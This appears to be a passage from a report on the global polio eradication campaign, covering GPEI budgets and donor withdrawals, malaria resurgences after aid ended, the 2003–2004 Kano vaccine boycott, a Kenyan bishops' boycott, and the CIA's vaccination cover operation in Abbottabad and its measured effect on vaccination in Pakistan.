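The final count for 2026 will probably be higher, because WHO adds cases for months after the paralysis begins. In late December 2025, a WHO bulletin on ReliefWeb listed 39 cases for that year, a quarter below the later figure. Afghanistan's count later rose from 9 to 21. Counts from early in the year are even less reliable. Global Health NOW wrote that eradication had "never seemed more achievable" after the world reported two cases in the first three months of 2026.

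### What a case costs

Dividing the 2025 budget by the year's 52 wild cases gives about $21 million per case, and readers may ask how many clinics or measles vaccines the same money would have bought. The same calculation gives odd results for other years. GPEI's budget was $907 million in 2023, according to Health Policy Watch, and is $786 million for 2026.

| Year | GPEI budget | Wild polio cases | Budget per case |
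|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $907 million | 12 | $76 million |
| 2025 | about $1.1 billion | 52 | $21 million |
| 2026 | $786 million | 60 by 8 December | $13 million |

Cost per case is a misleading measure of the campaign's value because it divides spending by the cases the campaign failed to prevent. By this measure, the campaign looks worst in 2023, when it was closest to success, and best in 2026, when cases rose. If cases reached zero, the cost per case would be infinite.

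It would make more sense to divide the budget by the cases the campaign prevented, but nobody can observe those. Global Health NOW cites a WHO estimate that polio could paralyse 200,000 children a year within a decade if funding lapsed. On that estimate, a budget of $1.1 billion is $5,500 for each case prevented. GPEI was more cautious in its 2024 announcement, writing of "many thousands" a year. If the true number were 20,000, each prevented case would cost $55,000. The WHO estimate also describes the result of years of neglect, so it can't be used to predict how many extra cases a smaller budget would cause next year.

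GPEI says it has prevented more than 20 million cases of paralysis since 1988, at an average of about $1,000 of donors' money per case. The real cost is probably higher, because this figure leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves, and routine vaccination would have prevented some of those cases anyway. Even if the real cost were several times higher, it would be a tiny fraction of $21 million.

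The $21 million figure is also misleading because much of the budget has nothing to do with wild virus. GPEI allots 27% of the 2022–2029 budget to Afghanistan and Pakistan, the two endemic countries, and 34% to fighting outbreaks elsewhere. Most of the rest goes to vaccine supply, surveillance, research and staff in other countries. If those two countries also received 27% of the budget in 2025, they had about $300 million, or less than $6 million per wild case.

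Vaccine-derived poliovirus now paralyses more people than wild poliovirus. WHO's May update lists 174 vaccine-derived cases of all three types over twelve months, 80 of them in Nigeria, and 44 wild cases. Vaccine-derived outbreaks start where too few children have been vaccinated, so spending less on vaccination would make them more likely. Sceptics can still fairly object that some of the campaign's money goes to repairing damage from its own vaccine.

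None of this proves that the money is well spent. A donor deciding whether to give another $100 million needs to know how much closer that sum would bring the end of polio, and cannot work this out from the cost per remaining case or the average cost per prevented case. The decision also depends on whether controlling polio would be a better aim than eradicating it.

### Who pays, and who has stopped

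The campaign depends heavily on two donors. Health Policy Watch reported in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation had provided 40% of GPEI's funding since 1988 and the United States 22.6%, or $4.5 billion.

The American position since then is unclear. In 2023 the United States spent about $264 million on polio. GPEI received $117 million of that, and most of the rest paid for CDC laboratory services and fieldwork by the charity World Vision. In January 2025 the country announced that it would leave WHO, and it left a year later. Hanan Balkhy, who heads WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office, said that losing support from CDC and USAID, the American aid agency, would cost GPEI $133 million in 2025 and WHO's own polio operations another $100 million a year. But in October, *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut* (Jerving, 2025) reported that American polio funding had so far held steady.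 Global Health NOW later named American reductions as a main cause of GPEI's budget cut. These accounts may refer to different funds, since the United States can keep spending on polio without sending the money through WHO.

Germany cut its contribution by more than a third, from $43 million in 2024 to $27 million in 2026.

In October 2025 GPEI set its 2026 budget at $786 million, 30% less than it had planned, and it was still $1.7 billion short of what it needed through 2029. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi that December, donors pledged $1.9 billion. About $1.2 billion of this was new money, and it reduced the gap to $440 million. The largest pledges were $1.2 billion from the Gates Foundation and $450 million from Rotary International. Pakistan promised $154 million, the Mohamed bin Zayed Foundation for Humanity $140 million, Bloomberg Philanthropies $100 million, Germany $62 million and the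 United States $46 million. (The pledges that GPEI lists add up to nearly $2.2 billion. The Gates Foundation matches some donations, so the list may count some money twice.)

Foreign governments pledged very little of this. Germany, the United States, Japan and Luxembourg together pledged $117 million, about 6% of the total and less than Pakistan alone. Canada and Saudi Arabia had made larger multi-year pledges earlier, of $151 million and $500 million. Still, the campaign relies more than ever on a single foundation. Its grants don't depend on elections, but if its priorities changed, no government looks able to replace it.

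The United Kingdom was the next donor to withdraw. It had given GPEI more than $1.75 billion over nearly four decades, about 8% of all donor contributions. In March 2026, the date given by Global Health NOW, the British government announced that it would end this funding, typically $67 million to $134 million a year. GPEI had calculated the $440 million gap before the announcement. If it had been counting on British money from 2026 to 2029, the withdrawal would widen the gap by about $270 million to $540 million.

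Polio had meanwhile reappeared in British sewage twice in early 2026, and the government put more money into surveillance and vaccination at home. As expected from the incentives described earlier, Britain kept up the spending that would protect British children even if the global campaign failed.

### Donor fatigue or general aid cuts

Donor fatigue is the decline of outside funding as a campaign runs on, misses deadlines or loses visibility. It differs from a general aid cut, in which polio loses money because a government wants to spend less abroad. A campaign might win back a tired donor by showing progress, but progress won't help much if a government has decided to spend the money at home.

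One way to tell these explanations apart is to compare a donor's cuts to polio with its cuts to other aid. Britain cut its total aid by 40% and its direct funding for GPEI by 100%, so the general cut can't be the whole explanation. Yet a government that has to save 40% usually closes some programmes and spares others rather than cutting each by 40%. Britain says it will still support polio work through WHO and through Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. This suggests that GPEI ranked low among British priorities, perhaps because of fatigue or because Britain prefers organisations that deal with many diseases.

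The American case looks more like a general cut, because the United States withdrew from WHO and reduced many kinds of humanitarian programme. Such cuts can harm polio eradication even when the polio budget is unchanged. In early 2025 USAID reported that it had supported 2,396 health facilities in Afghanistan over the past year, with more than 10,000 female health workers. If these clinics close, the campaign will lose places where mothers bring children for routine vaccination, and this loss will not appear in GPEI's accounts.

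The campaign's history also suggests that donor fatigue was not the main cause of the losses. By October 2024, donors had committed $4.5 billion to its strategy at the time, 24 years after the first deadline passed. Saudi Arabia returned with $500 million after nearly a decade without giving. Missed deadlines had not driven many donors away before rich countries began cutting their aid budgets generally. On this evidence, the losses began with those cuts, though fatigue may help explain why polio did worse than other programmes in Britain.

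One donor's exit can also weaken the others' reasons to stay. Money for eradication brings its full benefit only if the campaign finishes, and each departure makes that less likely. Shahin Huseynov, WHO's polio coordinator for Europe, told Global Health NOW that the British decision could set off "an avalanche of cuts". As in the earlier example, where every country gains if all act and loses if it acts alone, donors could leave because they expect others to leave, whatever they think of the campaign.

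### What GPEI cut in 2026

GPEI protected the endemic countries most from the cuts. Its 2026 action plan reduces spending in Afghanistan and Pakistan by 18% from 2025 and on outbreak response by 26%. Elsewhere, it reduces core staff and technical support by 32% and surveillance by 34%. These cuts took effect although donors had pledged $1.2 billion in new money just before the year began. Pledges can cover several years, and GPEI still described the 30% cut as in effect in its statement on the British exit.

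To manage on less money, GPEI planned to replace many national outbreak campaigns with local ones, use national consultants instead of international ones where possible, and stop supporting surveillance in polio-free countries. It also intended to "rationalize" the number of supervisors and social mobilizers (workers who persuade families to accept the vaccine) on each vaccination team, which presumably meant reducing it, given that year's cuts. Teams can still vaccinate the children of willing parents without mobilizers, so the cut may seem harmless at first but lead to more refusals later.

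The plan warns of "stalled or even reversed progress" in the endemic countries, and says that failure to control outbreaks could spread polio to places long free of it. Cutting surveillance risks health workers detecting outbreaks late. Polio had already persisted undetected for a long time in Borno. A country that tests less will also report less virus, even if it has just as much, so if donors judge the campaign by detections, cutting surveillance may make it look more successful for a while.

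The evidence that the cuts caused the rise in wild cases in 2026 is weak. The largest recent jump, from 12 cases in 2023 to 99 in 2024, came before the cuts, and cases fell in 2025 while American support was already disappearing. In 2026 cases rose in Afghanistan and fell in Pakistan, the two endemic countries, although GPEI grouped them together for the same 18% reduction. According to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), Afghan health authorities attribute the increase there to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. They have an obvious interest in blaming events across the border, and restrictions on vaccinators inside Afghanistan may matter as much. Any harm from lost funding may appear only after unvaccinated children have accumulated for several years.

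### What happened when malaria programmes lost their money

Malaria offers a longer record of what happens when funding stops. Cohen and colleagues reviewed malaria resurgences, 68 of which had been attributed to weakened control programmes. Of those 68, 39 involved a lack of resources (elsewhere the paper gives 37 for funding shortages). Many of the shortages began when a donor's commitment ended and the country could not afford to continue the work alone.

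Donors left for different reasons. In Thailand and Swaziland, as the first section described, malaria had become rare enough to seem unimportant. In Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, an American-led campaign cut admissions at the public hospital by about 95% between 1945 and 1947. Its backers then decided it was too expensive and cut its budget by 80%. By 1950 control measures no longer had any effect on transmission. In Zanzibar, USAID closed a project that appeared to be failing, with about $1 million still unspent. On the island of Pemba, the malaria rate rose from 23% in 1989 to more than 60% in 1994.

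Politics could end a programme's funding whether or not the programme was working. By 1959 Indonesia was using DDT to protect 17 million people from malaria. It scaled the work back after American assistance ended in the political turmoil of the early 1960s, and annual cases rose from under 6,000 in 1963 to 346,000 ten years later. In Ethiopia, USAID and WHO stopped funding after a military coup in 1974. Sprayers treated 117,040 houses that year and 8,139 in 1985. New malaria cases per person rose sixtyfold over the 1980s.

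A campaign can lose funding because it is doing well or because it is doing badly, and polio faces both risks. Donors may see 52 cases and conclude that the problem is almost solved, or see a deadline 29 years behind schedule and conclude that it never will be. Cohen and colleagues describe only the loss of funding that follows success, which they call an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, but their example from Zanzibar suggests that a reputation for failure can also cost a campaign its funding.

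How much of the malaria resurgence was due to lack of money is unclear. Few of the causes suggested in the review rest on detailed analysis, but of the 45 that do, 27 involved a weakened programme and only three involved technical problems such as resistance to insecticides or drugs. Writers usually blamed several things at once, though. For 44 of all 75 resurgences in the review, they cited conditions that made malaria spread more easily, such as migration, new farmland or warmer weather. Indonesia's mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT while its programme was losing American help, so the missing money can't explain the whole increase there.

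The events that drive donors out can also spread disease directly. A coup or a war can end foreign aid, scatter health workers and move infected people around the country in the same year. Anyone who then compared malaria before and after the aid stopped would attribute harm caused by the fighting to the loss of aid. The same problem arises with polio in Afghanistan, where government, aid and population movement have changed at around the same time.

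The review is also limited because Cohen and colleagues searched for malaria programmes followed by a resurgence, so it doesn't show how many programmes lost funding and still kept malaria down. The 39 cases show that funding losses often preceded a resurgence, but not how likely a funding loss is to cause one. The review also counts small and large increases in malaria alike. Writers may have had their own interests, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that those working for a national programme might be reluctant to blame it.

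Some countries kept their gains. Of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, mostly during the global campaign, the review lists only four where it later resurged. Taiwan stayed free of malaria even though conditions there favoured the disease and it had relied on donors to eliminate it. This is encouraging for countries that reach zero, but it doesn't prove that reaching zero made them safe. They may have had better health services from the start, which could have kept malaria away afterwards.

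Cohen and colleagues want malaria programmes to become more like routine immunisation, with budgets that do not depend on the current number of cases. GPEI has moved partly in this direction by transferring responsibility for surveillance and technical help to WHO's core budget, except in Afghanistan, Pakistan and 11 other countries. A permanent budget should be less vulnerable to donors who tire of one disease, but it does not protect against a government leaving WHO altogether, as the United States has done.

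## The 2003–2004 polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria

An eradication campaign can lose a region's cooperation while donors are still funding it. In August 2003 the government of Kano, a large and almost entirely Muslim state in northern Nigeria, suspended polio vaccination for eleven months because it suspected that the drops would make girls infertile. Nigeria's president supported the polio campaign throughout. But Jegede (2007) explains in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* that Nigerian states run their own primary health care. So a governor could halt a vaccination drive that the federal government had planned.

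### From a memo to a ban

The public dispute began on 21 July 2003 at a meeting of Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella group of northern Muslim organisations. Kaufmann and Feldbaum (2009), in *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*, quote a northern newspaper's account of the meeting. An emir, one of the region's traditional rulers, presented a memo about his people's fear that the vaccine was meant to reduce Muslim populations. Some senior emirs tried to dismiss it. Datti Ahmed, a Kano physician who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, then told reporters that his council suspected the vaccine was contaminated with HIV and anti-fertility substances. He called on the authorities to suspend vaccination and investigate.

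Sources disagree about how many states joined the boycott. Jegede counts three: Kano, Zamfara and Kaduna. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, count five, adding Bauchi and Niger. A news report from the time, Mail & Guardian's *Two more Nigerian states boycott polio campaign* (2004), explains the difference. It reports that Kaduna dropped its ban in late February 2004, the same week that Bauchi and Niger stopped cooperating. Five states therefore took part at some point, but probably no more than four at once. Bauchi, Niger and Zamfara each missed only one round of vaccination, according to Yahya's *Polio Vaccines* (2006). By April 2004 only Kano was still boycotting.

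The federal government tried to settle the matter with laboratory tests. On 29 October 2003 it appointed a committee, which sent samples abroad, and within a month it announced "incontestable evidence" that the vaccine was safe. Ahmed's council rejected the result, complaining that the committee did not properly represent Muslims. The government then appointed a second committee with members from Jama'atu Nasril Islam but none from the council. The council rejected that committee too. Meanwhile Haruna Kaita, a professor of pharmacy who had led a team testing the vaccine in India, reported traces of oestrogen, a female sex hormone, and called the vaccine "unwholesome, substandard and fake".

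The official answers to Kaita were not very consistent. In January 2004 a delegation from the federal government and WHO toured the north and called the amount of anti-fertility agent in the vaccine insignificant, which conceded that the vaccine contained some. GPEI said that impure water used in the testing had caused the reading, and that oestrogen at the reported level would not affect health. In February the government sent scientists and religious leaders to watch new tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia, then delayed the results without explanation.

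When the government declared the vaccine safe in March, the Sultan of Sokoto, northern Nigeria's highest-ranking traditional and spiritual leader, accepted the finding, but Kano still refused the vaccine. Its governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, had said in February that losing even ten children to polio was a lesser evil than leaving perhaps millions of girls infertile.

### Which grounds for distrust were reasonable

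Very little evidence supported the claims about HIV and sterilisation. The federal tests found no HIV, and the only laboratory support for the infertility claim was the disputed oestrogen reading. More than 50 Muslim countries had used the same vaccine. Some people in Kano found the claims implausible. A barber told Yahya that if white people wanted to destroy Nigerians, they could more easily poison the Coca-Cola or the biscuits.

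Still, the fear matched things people knew. In the 1980s Nigeria's military government adopted a population policy that set a limit of four children per woman. Jegede cites interviews in which Nigerians, including some in the south, said vaccination was rumoured to be a way of carrying out that policy.

Another northern leader, the Emir of Dutse, asked why Nigerian children should take an oral vaccine that was not good enough for American ones. The question was fair, but Nigerian children still faced wild polio, which American children no longer did, so taking the drops was much safer for a Nigerian child than going without them.

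Kano also had direct experience of a Western drug company. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American firm Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on children at a hospital there. Five of the 100 children given Trovan died, as did six of the 100 given the standard drug, ceftriaxone. These figures don't suggest that Trovan was deadlier, but critics allege that Pfizer gave the ceftriaxone group too low a dose, which would have made Trovan look better.

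The more serious complaint was about consent. Parents said they thought their children were getting the ordinary treatment that Doctors Without Borders was providing next door. A Nigerian government panel later called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug". Pfizer denied wrongdoing, but in 2009 it settled with Kano for $75 million, according to *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana*.

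The trial was back in the news just before the boycott. Ghinai and colleagues date the start of a court case against Pfizer to April 2003, while Jegede dates the families' lawsuit in New York to 2001. Both may be describing the same dispute, since an American court dismissed a suit over the trial and an appeals court had revived it by October 2003. Ahmed cited the trial when calling for the suspension, and complained again in April 2004 that Kano's people had served as guinea pigs with the approval of the health ministry and UN agencies.

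Archibong and Annan (2023), in *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, try to measure how much the scandal reduced vaccination. They compare how polio vaccination changed among the children of Muslim and non-Muslim mothers, between those born before the trial and those born after the *Washington Post* exposed it in December 2000. Vaccination among the Muslim mothers' children fell by 4 percentage points relative to the others. It was lowest for children born in 2002, so the decline seems to have started before the boycott. However, the later group includes children born as late as 2013, so some of the 4 points may be an effect of the boycott itself. The fall was concentrated in districts where Muslims were a minority. Where they were the majority, as in Kano, the estimated fall is only 1.4 points, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6.

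Neglect of ordinary health care was a better-documented grievance. In the North West zone, which includes Kano, only 4% of children had received all their routine vaccines in 2003, compared with 13% nationally. During a measles outbreak in 2001, vaccinators went house to house with polio drops while parents were mourning children who had died of measles. Yahya met a mother who had walked two hours to a clinic for measles vaccine and found none. A security guard complained of being unable to afford paracetamol at the hospital while strangers followed families indoors with free polio medicine.

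The campaign also took staff away from the clinics, as Dowdle had warned that eradication could. Health workers left their posts as often as six times a year, for up to 35 days at a time, and earned almost a month's minimum wage for each day of polio work. Many of the vaccinators who came to the door were girls between 9 and 14. Officials said that girls could enter homes closed to men, but parents found it insulting. Some who refused drops at home accepted the same vaccine from a nurse they knew, so at least part of the distrust concerned who was giving the vaccine. (Yahya's interviews date from mid-2005, and the controversy may have shaped what people said.)

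The Pfizer trial and the state of the clinics were good reasons to doubt the people offering the vaccine and to ask for independent tests, but they were not evidence about what was in it. Once several laboratories had examined the vaccine, continuing to refuse it put children at a known risk of paralysis to avoid a danger for which almost nobody outside Kano could find evidence.

### Why Kano held out

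The Iraq war began in March 2003, four months before Ahmed's call, and many northern Nigerians saw it as a war on Muslims. Kano's spokesman said that since September 11 the Muslim world had grown suspicious of anything from the West. The war probably helped the rumour spread but did not start it. Ghinai and colleagues cite a 2002 report in the *British Medical Journal* that Nigerians were already shunning the vaccine for fear of AIDS. The war also cannot explain why Kano behaved differently from its neighbours. Twelve Nigerian states had adopted sharia law and all heard the same news from Iraq, yet at most five suspended vaccination, and only Kano did so for nearly a year.

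Kano's own politics better explain why it persisted with the boycott. In April 2003 President Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south, won re-election against Muhammadu Buhari, a Muslim from the north, who challenged the result in court. The same month, Shekarau, from Buhari's party, won the governorship of Kano from Obasanjo's party with the support of Ahmed's council. The new governor therefore owed the council a favour and had something to gain from defying the president. A WHO official told Ghinai and colleagues that vaccination had become "a pawn" in an effort to get more federal money. If so, Kano was using the bargaining power that any holdout has over an eradication campaign.

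John Campbell, then the American ambassador, thought the safety of the vaccine had become a popular issue that northern leaders could not control, and that they "gave in with some reluctance". The two explanations are compatible, because a governor can give in to a popular fear and then find it useful. But most of the people Kaufmann and Feldbaum quote worked for the United Nations or the American government, and had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed local politicians. Kaita told Ghinai and colleagues that the polio authorities had mismanaged a simple scientific question by treating it as a religious and political one.

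### The settlement

The organisations running the campaign at first expected the rumours to fade, as similar ones had elsewhere. WHO's mandate also limited it to dealing with the federal government, which Kano distrusted. David Heymann, WHO's special envoy on polio, eventually broke with this convention and contacted Shekarau directly.

The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, also sent an envoy, Ibrahim Gambari. The UN does not normally ask diplomats to negotiate in their own country, but it made an exception for Gambari, whose father was a Muslim emir and whose mother came from the south. According to Gambari, Obasanjo approved the visits with the words "You get to where I find it difficult to get to." In early 2004 Gambari met the Sultan of Sokoto, the Emir of Kano, Buhari and Shekarau, and argued with Ahmed for four hours. He told both Shekarau and Ahmed that they should at least consider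 that they might be wrong, but neither gave way at once.

Muslim institutions abroad helped separate the vaccine from the quarrel with the West. In October 2003 the Organisation of the Islamic Conference urged those of its 57 member states that still had polio to do more against it. Senior scholars in Egypt and Saudi Arabia issued religious rulings in favour of vaccination. American officials considered having President George W. Bush write to Obasanjo, but some worried that open pressure from Washington would make matters worse.

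WHO's representative in Nigeria also made sure Governor Shekarau knew that if Kano kept refusing the vaccine, its travellers might have to take it at the airport, even on the pilgrimage to Mecca. It would be hard to call the drops a plot against Islam if Saudi Arabia required them of pilgrims. WHO did not publish its travel advice until August, after Kano had agreed to resume vaccination, so only the prospect of such rules could have influenced that decision.

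The final arrangements let Shekarau change course without admitting a mistake. Heymann suggested that a panel of paediatricians could recommend restarting vaccination. UNICEF quietly redirected vaccine made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, and Kano could say it had found a safer product. But Nigeria had been using Indonesian vaccine for years before the boycott, and Kano's team discovered that the manufacturer it had approved was already one of GPEI's suppliers.

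Buying from Indonesia therefore changed who chose the vaccine and who vouched for it, and many people had distrusted the earlier choice and assurances. But it did not refute the accusation against the earlier vaccine. Mail & Guardian's *Radical Nigerian Muslims still oppose polio vaccine* (2004) reported that Ahmed's council still opposed vaccination after Kano declared the vaccine safe.

Vaccination resumed on 31 July 2004. Voice of America's *Polio Vaccinations Resume in Nigerian State With One of World's Highest Infection* (2004) reports that Shekarau opened the drive by giving drops to his infant daughter. WHO Africa's *Kano State, Nigeria fully endorses OPV* (2004) instead describes him vaccinating his one-year-old daughter at a ceremony on 2 October, with Obasanjo present. He may have done it twice, since the vaccine takes several doses. The state spent more than 100 million naira of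 its own money on the drives in July and September, which is stronger evidence of commitment than either ceremony.

Nobody outside Kano's government knows which of these efforts mattered most. Some people told Kaufmann and Feldbaum that Shekarau must have made a deal with other Nigerian politicians, while others thought news of any deal would have leaked. The boycott may simply have stopped being useful to him.

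### How much damage the boycott did

Ghinai and colleagues report that polio cases in Nigeria rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. Virus from northern Nigeria spread to 20 countries that had been free of polio, and responding to the resulting outbreaks cost more than 500 million dollars. The virus reached Yemen and Saudi Arabia in 2005, and also Indonesia, whose vaccine Kano had accepted as trustworthy. Distrust affected other vaccines too. An American embassy cable from April 2004, posted by the news site Scoop, mentions reports that people in many parts of Kano were rejecting meningitis vaccine during an outbreak.

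Polio was already increasing before the boycott began, although people often attribute all these cases and costs to it. Yahya gives approximate figures for 2000 and 2003, and America Abroad Media's *The Campaign to Kick Polio Out of Nigeria* gives the figure for 2004.

| Year | Polio cases in Nigeria | Vaccination drives in Kano |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | fewer than 50 | running |
| 2002 | 202 | running |
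| 2003 | more than 350 | suspended from August |
| 2004 | 782 | resumed on 31 July |
| 2006 | 1,143 | running, with many refusals |

Cases at least quadrupled in the two years before the boycott, and nearly quadrupled in the two years that included it. If the earlier growth had continued, Nigeria would have had about 800 cases in 2004 even without a boycott. That comparison probably understates the boycott's effect, because better detection may explain part of the early rise. Kano also withdrew just as GPEI was about to intensify its work, with a drive in October 2003 for more than 15 million children in west and central Africa, so the boycott deprived the campaign of its best chance to slow an epidemic that was already growing.

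By October 2003, only about two months into Kano's ban, the virus had already reappeared in several neighbouring countries, so most of the children who passed it on must have been unprotected before the ban started. The neighbours were also vulnerable, as surveys from around that time put the share of fully immunised children at 18% in Niger, 31% in Togo and 36% in Cameroon.

The sources disagree about Kano's share of the cases. Samuel reported in *Polio vaccinations resume in Nigeria* that Nigeria had more than 430 cases in 2004 by the end of July, about 80% of the world's total, and that a quarter of Nigeria's cases were in Kano, which would give Kano about a fifth of the world's cases. But Kaufmann and Feldbaum write that WHO had evidence that 80% of the world's cases originated in Kano. WHO may have been tracing the virus's ancestry, in which case many cases in other states would count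 as originating in Kano. Otherwise, someone seems to have applied Nigeria's figure to Kano alone.

The 2006 peak is the hardest part to blame on the boycott, because vaccination had resumed two years earlier. The first drive reached 58% of Kano's children. UNICEF later reported that vaccinators were reaching nearly 75% of children in northern Nigeria, the highest figure ever recorded there. Even that was below the 83% required by Barrett's simple formula, and field staff had a financial interest in reporting success.

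Some of the missed children went unvaccinated because of the boycott's lasting effects. A vaccinator in Kano told Yahya in 2005 that mothers ran indoors with their children and that most households refused, although UNICEF had spoken of only small pockets of refusal. Others were missed because of older problems. *From Intense Rejection to Advocacy* lists poor coverage, poor supervision, lack of money and broken cold chains (the refrigeration that vaccines need) among the programme's problems before the allegations. The boycott probably caused much of the increase in 2004 and some of the later refusals, but the 500 million dollars is the cost of the whole epidemic, so the boycott alone must have cost less.

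### A boycott that failed in Kenya

In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops made a similar accusation with far less effect. The year before, they had claimed that a tetanus vaccine for women contained a contraceptive hormone. They then demanded tests of the polio vaccine, and the government postponed a vaccination drive to consult them. The two sides could not agree on a testing method, and the bishops told Catholics to boycott the August drive, which aimed to reach 6 million children in 32 counties.

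Njeru, Ajack and colleagues (2016), in *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage*, surveyed 90,157 children just after the drive. Assessors looked for the ink that vaccinators put on a child's finger and found that 93% had received the vaccine, down from 94% in the previous drive. Refusal accounted for 12% of the missed children, up from 6%, so refusals rose from about 0.4% to 0.8% of all children. Of the parents who gave their religion, 31% were Catholic, but coverage did not fall more in counties with more Catholics.

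Njeru and colleagues attribute the difference to the background of northern Nigerians, who made little use of modern health services (8% in 2003, against 64% in the south), remembered the Pfizer trial, and had just been through a bitter election. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it had no question about why parents ignored the bishops. Most of the researchers worked for the health ministry or WHO, the organisations whose vaccine the bishops were questioning.

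The bishops also had much less power than Shekarau. They could only ask parents to refuse, and vaccinators still came to every Catholic family's door. In Kano the government stopped the drives, so even willing parents were not offered the vaccine. The high coverage in Kenya therefore does not prove that Kenyan parents were more trusting, because nobody recorded whether parents in Kano would have accepted the vaccine during the ban. The Kenyan dispute was also shorter. After joint tests found the vaccine safe, the bishops did not ask parents to refuse it again during the September and December drives.

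### Certification

Kano took much longer to recover. *The global poliovirus eradication initiatives in Kano state, Nigeria* (Nwaze, Ieren and Okafor, 2025) reports that the state held 61 polio vaccination campaigns between 2009 and 2017 and that wild virus transmission ended there in 2015. Traditional rulers and Muslim clerics publicly endorsed the vaccine, and health camps offered malaria nets and deworming alongside the polio drops.

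Kano got rid of wild polio through repeated campaigns, before it had improved routine services at the clinics whose neglect had helped make the boycott popular. In 2017 only 8.5% of Kano's children had received three doses of the standard combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and other diseases. The share rose to 47% in 2019 and 77% in 2021. Nwaze and colleagues also cite coverage above 80% in most districts by 2019, so these figures are uncertain.

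Nigeria found no more wild poliovirus after the 2016 outbreak in Borno. In 2020, sixteen years after Kano lifted its ban, an independent commission certified Nigeria and the rest of WHO's African region free of wild poliovirus. By August 2021, Kano was vaccinating 3.3 million children against an outbreak of vaccine-derived virus.

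## The CIA's sham vaccination drive and trust in vaccines in Pakistan

The accusations that drove the Kano boycott had almost no evidence, but militants in Pakistan who accused vaccinators of spying could eventually cite a real case. In July 2011 The Guardian reported that the CIA, the American foreign intelligence service, had set up a vaccination drive to help it find Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The drive used hepatitis B vaccine and had no connection with the polio campaign, but militants used it to discredit polio vaccinators too.

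### The operation in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 American intelligence officers tracked one of bin Laden's couriers to a compound in Abbottabad, a garrison town in northern Pakistan. They wanted proof that bin Laden was there before sending soldiers into an allied country. The CIA could get it by comparing DNA from the children in the compound with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston that year. To get near the children, it recruited Shakil Afridi, a senior government doctor from the tribal areas on the Afghan border.

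According to The Guardian's investigation, which Common Dreams (2011) republished, Afridi arrived in March 2011 offering free hepatitis B vaccine. He bypassed the managers of the local health service and paid its junior staff generously, without telling them the purpose. The team started in a poor neighbourhood, Nawa Sher, to make the project look authentic. The vaccine is usually given in three doses, with the second a month after the first. In April, when Nawa Sher's children were due their second dose, Afridi moved the nurses to the wealthy suburb where bin Laden lived. Vaccination was a promising cover because health workers giving polio drops had been among the few outsiders to enter the compound.

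Accounts differ on what happened there. The Guardian reported that a nurse got inside carrying a handbag fitted with an electronic device while Afridi waited outside. *He Led the CIA to bin Laden—and Unwittingly Fueled a Vaccine Backlash* (Mullaney and Hassan, 2015), which draws on a Pakistani government inquiry, says that a woman at the gate told Afridi nobody was home. He left with a telephone number for the courier, and the calls the CIA intercepted became an important part of the case for a raid. The CIA probably never got the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May, and Pakistan arrested Afridi three weeks later.

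American officials object to calling the drive "fake". One told Mullaney and Hassan that the vaccinations were real and that the children would have received the full course if Pakistan had not arrested the doctor. The vaccine does seem to have been genuine. But the second doses in Nawa Sher were due in April and the arrest came in late May, so the arrest can't explain why the nurses left without giving them.

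### How two economists measured the effect

Just after the story broke, The Express Tribune reported that health officials in the north-western city of Peshawar expected no harm from it. The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist militant movement at war with the government, soon used the story in their propaganda. They had long claimed that polio drops sterilised Muslims, and in June 2012 they issued a religious edict citing Afridi as proof that "polio agents could also be spies".

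*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimates how the disclosure and the propaganda affected vaccination. It compares how vaccination changed after July 2011 in different kinds of district, a method called difference-in-differences, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also include changes that had other causes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that vaccination rises from 50% to 52% in districts with few Taliban sympathisers and falls from 45% to 37% in districts with many. The method assumes that both kinds of district would have changed by the same amount if the news had never come out. Vaccination in the districts with many sympathisers would then have risen by 2 percentage points, so the estimated effect there is a fall of 10 points rather than 8. Those districts' lower starting level does not matter, because the method compares only changes.

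To measure sympathy for the Taliban, the study uses each district's 2008 vote share for a coalition of Islamist parties with close Taliban ties. The coalition won 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts. The vaccination data come from a household survey and cover 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, all aged two or under when interviewers visited. Most Pakistani babies who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth. The main polio comparison is therefore between children born before March 2011, whose parents had mostly decided whether to get them a first dose by the time of the disclosure, and children born after it. The comparison leaves out children born in between.

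A vaccination counted only if the interviewer could see it on the child's card. The table gives the estimated fall in vaccination for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support. A standard deviation measures how far districts typically lie from the average.

| First dose of | Children with the dose on their card | Fall per standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall relative to the average |
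|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | 42% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | 45% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles vaccine | 28% | 5.4 points | 19% |

Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support (those with more support than 90% of districts) compared with districts at the 10th. These are proportional declines, and for polio the figures imply a drop of about 11 percentage points.

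The assumption about equal trends looks reasonable. Among children born before March 2011, the vaccination gap between districts with high and low Islamist support showed no trend by month of birth. The gap widened among children born after the disclosure and began to narrow among those born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had started working with religious leaders.

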